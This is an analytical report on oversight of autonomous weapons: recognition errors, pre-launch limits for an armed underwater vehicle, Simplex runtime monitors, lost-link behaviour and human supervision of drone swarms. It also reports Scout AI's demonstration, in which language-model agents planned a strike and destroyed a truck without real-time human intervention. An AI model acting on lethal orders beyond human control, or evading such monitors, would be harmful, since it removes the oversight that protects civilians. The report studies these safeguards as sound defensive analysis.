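Overall accuracy can hide a model's failure to recognise whole classes of target. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained models on one set of satellite radar images of ships and tested them on another. One model was right 64% of the time, but only because it labelled nearly everything as a cargo ship. It recognised none of the tankers or fishing boats.

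Camouflage causes a smaller drop. When Stein and colleagues tested the TNO detector on camouflaged vehicles, its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8. They then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9 without making the detector worse on ordinary vehicles. Their 303 test pictures were mostly close-ups from the ground with the vehicle still clearly visible, so results may differ for a drone's view from above.

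A model can also mistake harmless objects for targets. In *Mine-JEPA*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,170 sonar images, and it found about 91% of the mine-like objects in a small test set. When it had to separate mine-like objects, other objects and empty seabed, it did worst on the other objects. Decoys are made to resemble targets, so they should be at least as hard to tell apart from them. Attacking a decoy wastes a weapon, while a mistaken attack on a fishing boat could kill its crew.

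Navies try to adapt recognition models to new surroundings by retraining them. A 2023 US Navy SBIR request for research, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, warned that recognition gets worse in coastal waters because the software cannot reliably tell targets from marine life. Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* quotes a US defence official who said that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the one off Hawaii. Retraining the models used on the Navy's underwater vehicles once took up to six months, and Verdict reports that a programme called Project AMMO cut this to a few days. But a vehicle already on patrol has to receive the new model, and sending even an 11 MB model over a 1 kbit/s acoustic link would take about a day. The update would probably have to wait until the vehicle surfaced or came home.

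### Does the score reveal an unfamiliar object?

Unfamiliar objects would be less dangerous if the model gave them low confidence scores, because a strict threshold would then stop the attack. Awais and colleagues tested whether models do this by removing one type of ship from the training images and comparing the models' confidence on that type with their confidence on the others. They repeated the test with three ship types, two sets of images and six models. They measured the probability that a random unfamiliar ship gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than chance.

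For the ordinary confidence score, the best model's result ranged from 42% to 75% and was below 50% in three of the six cases. In those three, even the best model tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar ships than about the familiar ones. Another method runs the image through the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary, but its best results were only 49% to 52%. Measuring how far an image lies from the training examples worked better, with best results of up to 88%, but in one case it reached only 48%.

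Shaya found a similar problem with gaps in the training images. For some vehicle types, the network had trained only on images taken 45 degrees away from the test angle. For the others, it had also trained on images from the test angle. It recognised the first group only 9% of the time, and in almost 90% of cases it mistook them for vehicles from the second group. An operator who saw only the second group's results would think the network worked fairly well at the test angle.

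*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that statistical methods can guarantee a maximum error rate only if the objects in the field resemble those that engineers used to calibrate the model. The guarantee no longer applies when the surroundings change, which is when a commander would most need it.

Shaya suggests a simpler check. The software can compare the current viewing angle with those in its training images and pass the image to an analyst if the difference is too large. A drone that is out of contact could not reach an analyst, so it would have to hold its fire. The check would also miss other kinds of unfamiliarity, such as a new background.

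### Language models that give the orders

Scout AI, an American start-up, has given much larger models a wider role. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes the company's 2026 demonstration in central California. Given a short command, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and assigned parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on an off-road vehicle and several drones. These smaller models sent commands to the software that controlled the machines. The vehicle carried the drones to a set point and released them, and one drone destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

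Jacobs writes that no human intervened in real time. Scout AI says the commander approves the plan before the system carries it out. Both can be true. Whether the weapon counts as autonomous under the American definitions depends on whether the commander picked out that particular truck.

At two bytes per parameter, the largest model would need at least 200 GB of memory, so it would probably run on a server or a large vehicle. The drones would then need a link to receive a new plan. If the link failed, the smaller models on the drones would have only the last instructions they received.

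Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, argues that such a system can adapt, while older military systems can only follow fixed scripts. Michael Horowitz, a professor and former Pentagon official, agrees that the United States needs to use AI in defence to stay competitive, but says it is hard to verify that these models are reliable and secure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a similar objection in February 2026 when it refused a Pentagon demand to remove its safeguards, saying that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Its chief executive added that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. The company was judging the models of early 2026, and said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence.

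A classifier can mislabel an object, but a language model can also misread the order or pass a faulty instruction to another model. A commander who reviews the plan at the start may catch a misreading. However, Scout AI says its system adjusts the plan as the situation changes, and an error in an adjustment could go unnoticed if the vehicles were out of contact.

Scout AI replies that it designed the software to follow set rules of engagement and international law, and it expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment. It has since raised $100 million and plans to start with logistics and then move on to autonomous weapons, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by OODA Loop. The demonstration showed that the models could carry an order through to a strike, but one destroyed truck is not enough to estimate an error rate. The drones can also follow a rule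 against attacking civilian vehicles only if their models can recognise one.

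## What limits can people set before launch, and can the machine keep to them?

A commander who cannot contact a weapon can still restrict it through orders loaded before launch. On-board software can enforce some limits, such as an end date or a cap on the number of torpedoes, almost perfectly. It can enforce a ban on attacking civilian vessels only as well as it can recognise them. Most limits do nothing about events nobody foresaw.

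### Seven limits for one patrol

Suppose a navy sends an armed AUV to watch a strait for ten days and attack one class of enemy submarine, the invented Class K. The AUV cruises at 3 knots, or about 133 km a day, and raises an antenna at 06:00 each morning to exchange messages by satellite. It would travel 1,333 km in all, which is realistic. The Envoy AUV has covered more than 2,000 km under water on a hydrogen fuel cell, according to Marine Technology News' *Cellula Robotic Envoy AUV Surpasses 2,000km Submerged on Hydrogen Fuel Cell*. In plain words, the commander's limits might be:

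| Limit | Order |
|---|---|
| Area | The AUV may attack only a submarine inside a box 30 km long and 20 km wide. |
| Time window | It may attack only between 06:00 on day one and 06:00 on day eleven. |
| Target profile | It may attack only a submerged submarine whose sound matches Class K on two separate passes. |
| Number of attacks | It may fire two torpedoes in all, and only one at any submarine. |
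| Forbidden objects | It may never attack a surface vessel, or anything within 3 km of the ferry route. |
| Conditions for aborting | It must hold its fire and leave the strait if a navigation sensor fails or its possible position error exceeds 3 km. |
| Expiring authorisation | It may attack only within 36 hours of the last message that renewed its permission. |

The cap on attacks limits the damage if the model is wrong or a fault makes the software repeat the same false alarm, but it doesn't make any single attack more likely to be right. The area and time limits let the commander use what people know about the strait. If no neutral navy plans to send submarines through it during a particular week, the commander can restrict attacks to that week, which keeps neutral submarines out of reach however badly the model performs.

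The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* proposes a formal way to write mission orders. The school, which trains American naval officers, holds that officers must keep supervisory control of armed robots even when they might lose direct communications with them. Its researchers write a mission as a series of tasks with constraints that either people or a robot could follow. Before launch, software checks that the orders are properly formed and suit the particular vehicle. The researchers have demonstrated this in computer simulations of a search mission. The check should catch an order that the vehicle cannot carry out, but it would not catch a badly chosen operating area.

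### A ceasefire, a neutral submarine and a navigation fault

At noon on day four, the two sides agree to a ceasefire. A Class K submarine on its way home still matches the target profile and is still inside the box and the time window. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, said in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that a drone without a link can base a decision to strike only on the data it already has on board, which is a problem when conditions change quickly.

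Of the seven limits, only the expiring authorisation helps here. The AUV last renewed its authorisation at 06:00 on day four. If the next morning's contact works, the commander can cancel the attack order 18 hours into the ceasefire. If it fails, the authorisation expires at 18:00 on day five, 30 hours into the ceasefire. Without an expiry time, an AUV that had lost contact could keep attacking for almost seven days.

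A commander with a legal duty to call off an attack might want a shorter period than 36 hours. But the AUV would then have to make contact more often, which makes it easier to find, and a short delay could leave it unable to attack. An opponent who blocked the messages could also disarm it without finding it. The navy could instead broadcast a short renewal code by very-low-frequency radio and stop broadcasting when a ceasefire began. The AUV would not have to raise an antenna, but it would have to come within about 20 m of the surface to receive the code, which would have to be hard to forge.

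On day six, a submarine from a neutral country enters the box. It is also a Class K, because the shipyard sold the design to several navies. The model identifies the class correctly, so better recognition would not prevent the attack. The Naval Postgraduate School says that telling friend, foe and neutral apart is much simpler at sea than on land. That seems plausible for surface ships, which usually broadcast their identity and fly a flag, but a submerged submarine does neither.

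People therefore have to deal with this risk before launch. They can find out who else operates that class of submarine and change the box or the dates. If they can't rule out a neutral submarine, they can require the AUV to report each contact and wait for approval. But if the AUV connects by satellite once a day, the submarine would usually be gone before an answer came.

On day eight, the instrument that measures the AUV's speed over the seabed starts to give false readings. The vehicle leaves the box while its computed position stays inside, so the software finds no limit broken. The order to abort after a sensor failure works only if the software detects the failure. *ACCESS* (2024) describes software that detects failures by comparing an AUV's sensor readings during the mission with models that engineers prepared beforehand. A sensor that stops working should be easy to detect this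 way, but one that is slightly wrong could go unnoticed for longer.

### Why the permitted area has to shrink

A submerged AUV's estimate of its position gradually becomes less accurate, even when its navigation system is working properly. Satellite navigation signals do not reach it underwater, so it uses dead reckoning, which calculates its position from its speed and heading since the last known point. Each small error carries over into the next estimate. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) concludes that this drift makes dead reckoning alone unsuitable for long missions.

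Engineers usually express drift as a percentage of the distance travelled. *Robust Model-Aided Inertial Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2018) describes a one-hour experiment in which the error on resurfacing was within 0.5%. At that rate, an AUV could be 2 km from its computed position after 400 km, which is three days at 3 knots. If it computed that it was 1 km inside the box, it could be 1 km outside.

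The commander therefore must take 2 km off every side of the permitted area. This leaves a box of 26 km by 16 km, or 69% of the original area. The table shows how much depends on the quality of the navigation system if the AUV gets no outside correction. It leaves out the commander's 3 km rule, which at 0.5% would end the hunt after 600 km, midway through day five.

| Error as a share of distance | Error after 400 km (three days) | Error after 1,333 km (ten days) | Share of the box left after ten days |
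|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 80 m | 270 m | 96% |
| 0.5% | 2 km | 6.7 km | 19% |
| 5% | 20 km | 67 km | None |

HUGIN Endurance, an 8-ton AUV, travelled 1,200 nautical miles and returned with a position error of about 0.02% of the distance travelled, according to Defense Advancement's *AUV Completes Record-Breaking Multi-Week Fully Autonomous Mission*. It had received its last position update 10 hours into the dive. *Improving Self-Consistency in Underwater Mapping Through Laser-Based Loop Closure (Extended)* (2023) gives an error of 0.01% for the best systems, while *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026) reports 5% to 10% in trials of about 15 minutes.

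That last paper used the largest error at any point in each trial, because the final error can be misleadingly small when a vehicle runs repeated tracks. The HUGIN figure is a final error. An AUV that patrols a box also runs repeated tracks, so its commander should plan for the largest error during the patrol.

A position fix resets the error. If the AUV got one from satellites every morning, drift of 0.5% would never add up to more than about 0.7 km. But satellite navigation can fail or be jammed near a defended strait. Acoustic beacons on the seabed also work, but someone has to install them. Another method compares the water's depth with a map of the seabed. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019) reports that this kept the error bounded on three missions in the Southern Ocean of up to 195 km and 77 hours. It would work badly over a flat seabed.

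The margin also has to allow for how far the torpedo can travel. If it could chase a submarine for 10 km in any direction, no point in a box 20 km wide would be far enough from the edge to keep the explosion inside. The commander would have to limit the torpedo's run as well, or accept that the box restricts only where an attack starts.

### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked program on board that overrides the main software when the vehicle is about to break a limit. Many monitors follow a design called Simplex, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has three parts:

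- A complex controller does the work. It may contain neural networks that nobody can fully verify.
- A simple controller keeps the vehicle safe or brings it back to safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that it need not be able to do everything the complex one does, which is why engineers can keep it simple enough to check.
- A switch gives control to the simple controller when the complex one's actions might become unsafe. It can also switch back once the vehicle is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains.

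Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor measured the distance to obstacles with a laser scanner. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m per second when an obstacle was fairly near and at 1 m per second when the obstacle was nearer. If the obstacle was very close, the rover stopped, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

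The team threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another run, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The rover weaved more than usual, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it finished the course. The monitor ran in an isolated part of the computer so that an attack on the part running the network could not reach it.

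It should be easier to guard a torpedo launch than to guard a moving rover. A rover needs room to brake, so its monitor has to act early, while a torpedo that is still in its tube only has to stay there. On the AUV, the monitor could sit between the main software and the launch mechanism. For a contact whose estimated position is inside the box, it would pass on a command to fire only if all four of these conditions held:

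d ≥ rs + e,  t ≤ T,  t − t₀ ≤ L,  n < N

d is the contact's estimated distance from the nearest edge of the box, r is the drift rate, s is the distance travelled since the last position fix, and e is the possible error in the sonar's estimate of the contact's position. t is the current time, T is the time the window closes, and t₀ is the time of the last renewal. L is 36 hours, n is the number of torpedoes already fired, and N is two.

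The program only compares a few numbers, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they could check a neural network. If its inputs are right and the launch mechanism accepts commands only from this program, the AUV cannot fire outside these limits, whatever its main software does. The time limits are the most dependable, since a clock that gains or loses one part in a million is off by less than a second after ten days.

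The area limit is weaker because the monitor has to use a position estimate that drifts. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes a similar point about some simple switching rules, whose guarantees are only as good as their mathematical description of the safe region. Here the weak point is r, which comes from trials, and the real drift may be worse than anything the engineers measured.

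The monitor should also differ in design from the software it checks. *GURU* reports that the main concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is a backup with a different design. A fleet of identical AUVs raises the same concern, because they could all make the same mistake.

Engineers can combine several monitors. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, gives a drone separate monitors for its route, movements and battery. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a car could follow a command and still avoid restricted regions and complete its mission within its remaining budget. A similar monitor could stop the AUV from chasing a submarine if the chase would leave it without enough energy to get home.

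Militaries are testing such containment on aerial drones too. Saab's *BlueBear successfully demonstrates autonomous containment technology for the RAF* describes a flight demonstration of a system meant to contain drones safely and keep those in a swarm out of each other's way. The system had been in development for 18 months.

### Why the monitor cannot check for civilians

No sensor measures whether a vessel is civilian. The software has to infer this from sound, shape and behaviour, usually with the kind of learned model that the monitor is supposed to check. Engineers could give the monitor a second model, but that model would make errors too, and both might fail on the same unfamiliar ship. The monitor can't rely on the first model's confidence score either, because the score may stay high when the model is wrong.

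Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem by designing a monitor that didn't use the camera. Their laser scanner measured distance directly, and the monitor only had to establish that something was in the way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design from control to perception, where learned models and safety-checked methods work together. Verifying that an object is present is still much easier than verifying whose it is.

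People can sometimes limit where a weapon goes instead of relying on the machine to identify the target correctly. If they prevent the torpedo from rising above a depth of 40 m, for example, it cannot hit a ferry, even if the model has mistaken the ferry for a submarine. But this limit would not protect the neutral submarine on day six.

### A drone that chose its own target in Sweden

In a January 2026 test in Sweden, a drone searched for targets, chose one and bombed it. Amir (2026) reported the test in September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, under a headline that says the drone relied on a human-drawn map. The drone was a loitering munition, which searches or waits over an area before it strikes. BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, and the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software.

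Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone's mission began with the press of a button. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set the mission's parameters, and a pilot stood by with a working link, though the drone did not need the link to finish.

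Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes an arctic demonstration, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test, and explains how the company's software ranks targets. The software scores each detected object with a weighted formula, using criteria that people can set for the mission, and targets the object with the highest score. It keeps updating the ranking, so the target can change in flight if an object with a higher score comes into view. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

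People therefore influenced the choice through the map and the criteria, but the software picked the vehicle. This makes the drone an autonomous weapon under the American definitions, and an operator-supervised one as long as the pilot can stop it.

The test is weaker evidence that such a drone will keep to its limits. None of the five modules Scaleout describes, from reconnaissance to steering, is an independent monitor, though the drone may have had one elsewhere, such as in its flight controller. A pilot could also have stepped in. Circumstances had little time to change during the test, whereas the AUV's ten-day patrol would last 2,700 times as long.

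### What a vehicle does when the link fails

For a drone under radio control, the lost-link behaviour starts when the signal disappears. The AUV is out of contact nearly all the time, so its link has failed only when it misses a scheduled contact. The main options have different costs and dangers:

| Behaviour | Military cost | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | An opponent can end the mission by jamming the link. | The vehicle may reveal its base, or come home armed and off course. |
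| Wait in place | The vehicle uses up its battery, and the target may leave. | A circling drone may come down on people, and its orders may be out of date when the link returns. |
| Surface, or land | The vehicle gives up its concealment and may be lost. | A ship may hit it, or someone may capture a live weapon. |
| Disarm | A lawful target may pass unharmed. | The explosive is still on board, and the disarming mechanism may fail. |
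| Continue | There is no immediate cost. | Nobody can stop a mistaken or outdated attack. |

Letting a drone continue after it loses contact is less dangerous if a person has already chosen its target, because a drone that is still searching may attack something nobody has looked at. A unit could therefore set a drone to continue if it has a marked target and return if it does not.

If drones returned every time they lost contact, bystanders would be safer, but many attacks would fail because defenders tend to jam drones close to the target. The Department of Defense does not require that much caution. Its directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as "never engaging targets".

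A vehicle can also go through several behaviours in turn. After a missed contact, the AUV could stay armed until its 36 hours ran out, then disarm and keep watching the strait. If it missed two more contacts, it could leave for an agreed meeting point and surface there.

Scaleout tried something similar, without weapons, in a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force. According to Tom's Hardware, the connection to one of its ground computers got worse and then failed. The computer kept detecting objects, stored its records and sent them in order of priority once it was back online. An AUV could do the same after disarming, so the navy would lose its chance to attack but would still learn what had passed through the strait.

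## How can a few people supervise a swarm?

One person can direct a hundred drones if software decides which drone does what, but cannot carefully examine a hundred proposed targets in a few minutes. How well a small crew can control a swarm therefore depends mostly on how many decisions about targets the crew has to make. It also depends on the communication links between the drones, because an order to stop may reach only some of them.

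### How the drones coordinate

The simplest method gives each drone a few rules about its neighbours. It might keep at least 10 m from the nearest drone, match the average speed of those around it and stay within 50 m of them. Drones that follow such rules fly as a flock, although no program describes the flock as a whole. They need few radio messages, or none if they can see one another with cameras, so jamming affects them less. But Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) point out in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, that the result is hard to predict.

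Drones can also agree on something by passing messages. Suppose three drones estimate how far a truck is from a bridge, and get 100, 110 and 150 m. The middle drone can exchange messages with both of the others, but they can't reach each other. In each round, every drone adjusts its estimate:

new estimate = own estimate + ⅓ × the sum of (neighbour's estimate − own estimate)

After one round the estimates are about 103, 120 and 137 m, and after two they are 109, 120 and 131 m. They converge on 120 m, the average of the original three. If one drone had measured a different truck, the estimates would still converge on 120 m, even though the road there would be empty.

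Many swarms divide up tasks by auction. One drone announces a task, such as striking a marked truck, and the others reply with bids, such as their distance from the truck. The lowest bid wins. In an example from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, a person chooses the target and authorises the whole swarm to attack, and the drones then determine which of them should strike based on their distance and payload. The auction decides only which drone strikes. If the software also adds targets to the task list, no person has chosen those targets.

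A lead drone can assign the tasks instead. This makes the swarm more predictable, but an opponent can cripple it by shooting down the leader unless another drone takes over. Designers can set the order of succession in advance, for example by giving control to the drone with the lowest tail number.

### When messages are late or the swarm splits

Suppose 20 drones are searching a valley when a ridge separates them into groups of 12 and 8 that cannot exchange messages. Both groups have the same truck on their target list, so each holds an auction to choose an attacker and sends a drone. The second drone may hit a wreck, along with anyone who has come to help the crew. A double attack can also happen within one group. If the message naming the winner is late and the software treats silence as a win, two drones will set off.

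Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that both sides know they have agreed, because the last message may have been lost. Drones that attack without full confirmation will therefore sometimes attack twice. Making every drone wait until the others confirm the plan is safer when there may be bystanders, but the drones will then sometimes not attack at all.

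A recall can go wrong in the same way. If the operator's order reaches only the group of 12, the other eight carry on. The operator can see that eight drones have not acknowledged the order, but can't tell whether they missed it or their replies got lost. If the two groups meet again, the drones will have conflicting orders. Numbering the orders lets the newer one replace the older. A swarm that followed the majority instead could go back to an attack its operator had cancelled. Only an authorisation that expires, like the AUV's 36-hour limit, will stop drones that no message can reach. For a swarm over a valley, the authorisation might last a few minutes.

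Badly timed orders can also do harm. In *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019), Verbruggen, a researcher on military innovation, explains that a swarm takes time to rearrange itself after a command. If an operator sees it partly scattered and sends several orders to regroup, the orders may scatter it further, so waiting is sometimes better. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may not suit decisions where timing is critical, which would rule out many military uses.

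### What the operator decides

Operators can command a swarm at several levels of detail. The table assumes armed drones with permission to carry out the order.

| Command | Example | What the operator decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| By individual drone | "Drone 4, hit the rear of this tank." | The target, the drone and the point of impact | How to get there |
| By group | "Group B, destroy this tank." | The target and the group | Which drones strike, and in what order |
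| By area | "Destroy any tank in this box." | The place and the kind of target | Which objects are tanks, and which to attack |
| By goal | "Keep enemy vehicles off the bridge." | The purpose and the limits | Which vehicles to attack, when and how |
| By spoken order | Any of the above | The same as for the equivalent typed order | The same, plus what the words mean |

A demonstration on a Maryland farm shows an operator commanding drones individually. Auterion, an American company whose software also guides strike drones in Ukraine, flew five small quadcopters in a V towards a working British tank from the Cold War. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an August Bloomberg report, the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's picture and selected five patches of the tank, one for each drone. The operator then lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. The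 drones, carrying chalk instead of explosives, flew the last 200 m under their own guidance and hit the tank's side one after another.

The operator had to identify only one object, even though five drones attacked it. Sending fifty drones against one tank would require no more judgement about the target than sending five, but sending them to look for fifty different vehicles would require fifty identifications.

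Engineers often write a playbook of tactics for commanding drones as a group, and the operator picks one. Verbruggen expected this to be the most common method on the battlefield, but warned that a playbook reflects its designers' intentions and may not fit what the operator wants. In December 2020, the US Air Force dropped two bombs that could coordinate using a playbook, as part of its Golden Horde programme. They hit the wrong target, according to Beyond the Horizon's *Drone swarms coming sometime to a war near you just not today*. The Air Force said a faulty software load had kept new target locations from reaching the bombs' navigation systems, so the bombs flew to a preset fallback point.

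Operators who command a swarm by area don't have to plan routes. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from aircraft, its planners first asked for a flight plan for each drone. But the drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners needed a box of airspace to keep them in instead. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a more flexible version, in which an operator in virtual reality marks regions on a touch tablet. The drones then spread out so that they spend time in each region in proportion to its importance. If one city block had 60% of the total importance, the swarm would spend about 60% of its time there. This worked without constant supervision, but the task was exploration. An order to attack whatever the drones find in an area would leave a much larger decision to the software.

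A person who gives vehicles a goal can still approve each step. In CODE, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the vehicles proposed actions and a supervisor could approve them, reject them or send the vehicles to collect more data. Software has since become much better at turning goals into actions. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill". In a 2026 demonstration described by Jacobs, Scout AI's system turned a short phrase into a plan and a strike on a truck. This progress makes it more important to know which targets the software will select to meet a goal.

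The Pentagon also wants commanders to be able to speak their orders. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) announced the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge. It offers up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet. Companies that fail one round cannot enter the next. The general in charge of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group wanted orders in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". In November, the department said it would publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

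At least two of the winning bids for the first stage included OpenAI technology. People familiar with the plans said it would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions and would have no authority over targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). But a translation error can change the target. If the software misses the "don't" in "don't fire north of the road", it turns a prohibition into an order. An operator could catch the error if the system drew its interpretation on a map and waited for confirmation.

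### How many drones one person can handle

Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate an operator's capacity with a figure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot's neglect time is how long it can work acceptably without attention, and its interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. Together they determine the fan-out, which is the number of robots one operator can handle. If a drone can search alone for 300 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 300/20 + 1 = 16, because the operator can serve 15 other drones while the first one searches.

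The fan-out formula can give a large number even when nobody could responsibly supervise that many drones. Suppose each of 50 drones proposes a target every five minutes. One operator would receive 10 proposals a minute and have six seconds for each. With an interaction time of 6 seconds and a neglect time of 294 seconds, the fan-out is 50, but six seconds is hardly enough to look at an image, check for bystanders and compare the location with a list of protected buildings.

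Proposals also arrive unevenly. Several drones may find the same convoy at once, and an operator who is busy all the time has no time to clear the backlog. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. The participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about the situation. The results suggested that performance falls once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

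The table applies that threshold to the swarm of 50. It assumes that any member of the crew can take the next proposal.

| Time to check one proposal | People needed if they never pause | People needed if each is busy at most 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 8 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 15 |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 29 |

Designers can reduce the number of people needed to supervise a swarm by making the drones propose fewer targets, for example by setting a stricter threshold or combining reports of the same vehicle. They can also make the drones more independent, which raises neglect time. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a warning that this independence may leave operators less aware of the situation, more complacent and less skilled, and so less prepared when a drone needs them.

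The largest trials of one person commanding many robots were part of OFFSET, a DARPA programme that developed swarms to support infantry in cities and ended in 2021. The area-command system with the touch tablet came from its third field test. In the final exercise, one team estimated its swarm commander's workload with an algorithm that combined five components, including mental effort and speech. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that the estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. They conclude that one person can deploy 100 robots of different types in realistic conditions.

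That result is encouraging for searching buildings or placing robots around a city block. But the robots were unarmed, so the commander did not have to approve lethal attacks at the rate in the table. Commanders also had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work among five roles over five large field experiments. The swarm commander planned the mission, and a separate swarm operator gave the robots their orders. A health engineer, a field operations officer and support staff filled the other roles. Some of these people were needed only because of short battery life and the tests' safety rules, but an army would also need people to launch, recover and repair its drones.

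### Why people approve wrong targets

An operator who has time to check a proposal may still accept it too easily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task in which they monitored gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

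The experiment shows that adding a person to check a machine does not give two independent checks, because the person may look less carefully when the machine has already checked. The experiment tested students in a simulator rather than trained officers, so these figures do not predict how often a drone operator would err.

In a survey experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. They report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting without making them much better at catching errors.

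The effect on a swarm can be large if most of its proposals are wrong. In the earlier example of a recognition model in a place with few targets, only 32% of alarms were right. If an operator approved all the correct proposals and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, about 17% of approved attacks would still be on unlawful targets. If haste or automation bias led the operator to reject only half of the wrong ones, that share would be 51%.

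Human checks have worked in at least one recent trial. Swarm Forge is a Pentagon competition in which 27 companies develop autonomous swarms. In its January 2026 live-fire test in Florida, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to Auterion (2026). InternetUA reports that the targets were inflatable tanks. In a harder round in June, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacks on white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, but human commanders rejected the proposals. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to find white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert.

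The official described people in these trials as "on the loop" because the drones could find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirmed the choice. But a commander who has to confirm each target is usually said to be "in the loop". The difference would have mattered for the pickups if the link had failed, because drones that were allowed to attack unless a commander objected could still have attacked.

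A position check should also have stopped the drones from proposing these vehicles, which were outside the area, but it would not have stopped them from proposing a white pickup inside it. The official said no single company could yet do everything the Pentagon wanted, and that the Pentagon expected to combine several. For the next round, in September, it planned to launch several drones from one launcher. Auterion has already controlled two swarms of 11 drones each, so the number of vehicles is growing while the companies are still working on recognition.

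### Can engineers verify the group?

Engineers can test whether one drone follows its rules, but that doesn't show whether 50 of them will behave acceptably together. If each drone could be in any of 10 states, the swarm could be in 10⁵⁰ combinations, far too many to test. Verbruggen adds that most tests take place in simulations or laboratories, without the noise and changing conditions that make swarms unpredictable, and that errors are hard to recreate.

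A group can also fail while every member works as designed. Suppose a drone may attack only after two reports of the same target. Drone A wrongly classifies a civilian pickup as military and tells drone B. B can't see the pickup but passes the report on, and A receives it back. If the software counts this as a second report, A attacks because of a single mistaken observation. Engineers can prevent this by labelling each report with the drone that made the observation, but only if they anticipate the problem.

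Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts consider a swarm's collective behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think engineers can predict simple patterns or control them through design. The two researchers found no general method for deriving the group's behaviour from its members' rules. They also found that the simplest designs are usually the most predictable, while those with no leader cope better with losses and jamming. Choosing a behaviour from a fixed library combines predictability with resilience, but works badly in situations the library doesn't cover. Verbruggen accepts that verifying a swarm is not fundamentally impossible, but she still wants people to keep some control after launch, because drones in a swarm respond to one another and can do far more once launched than a conventional munition.

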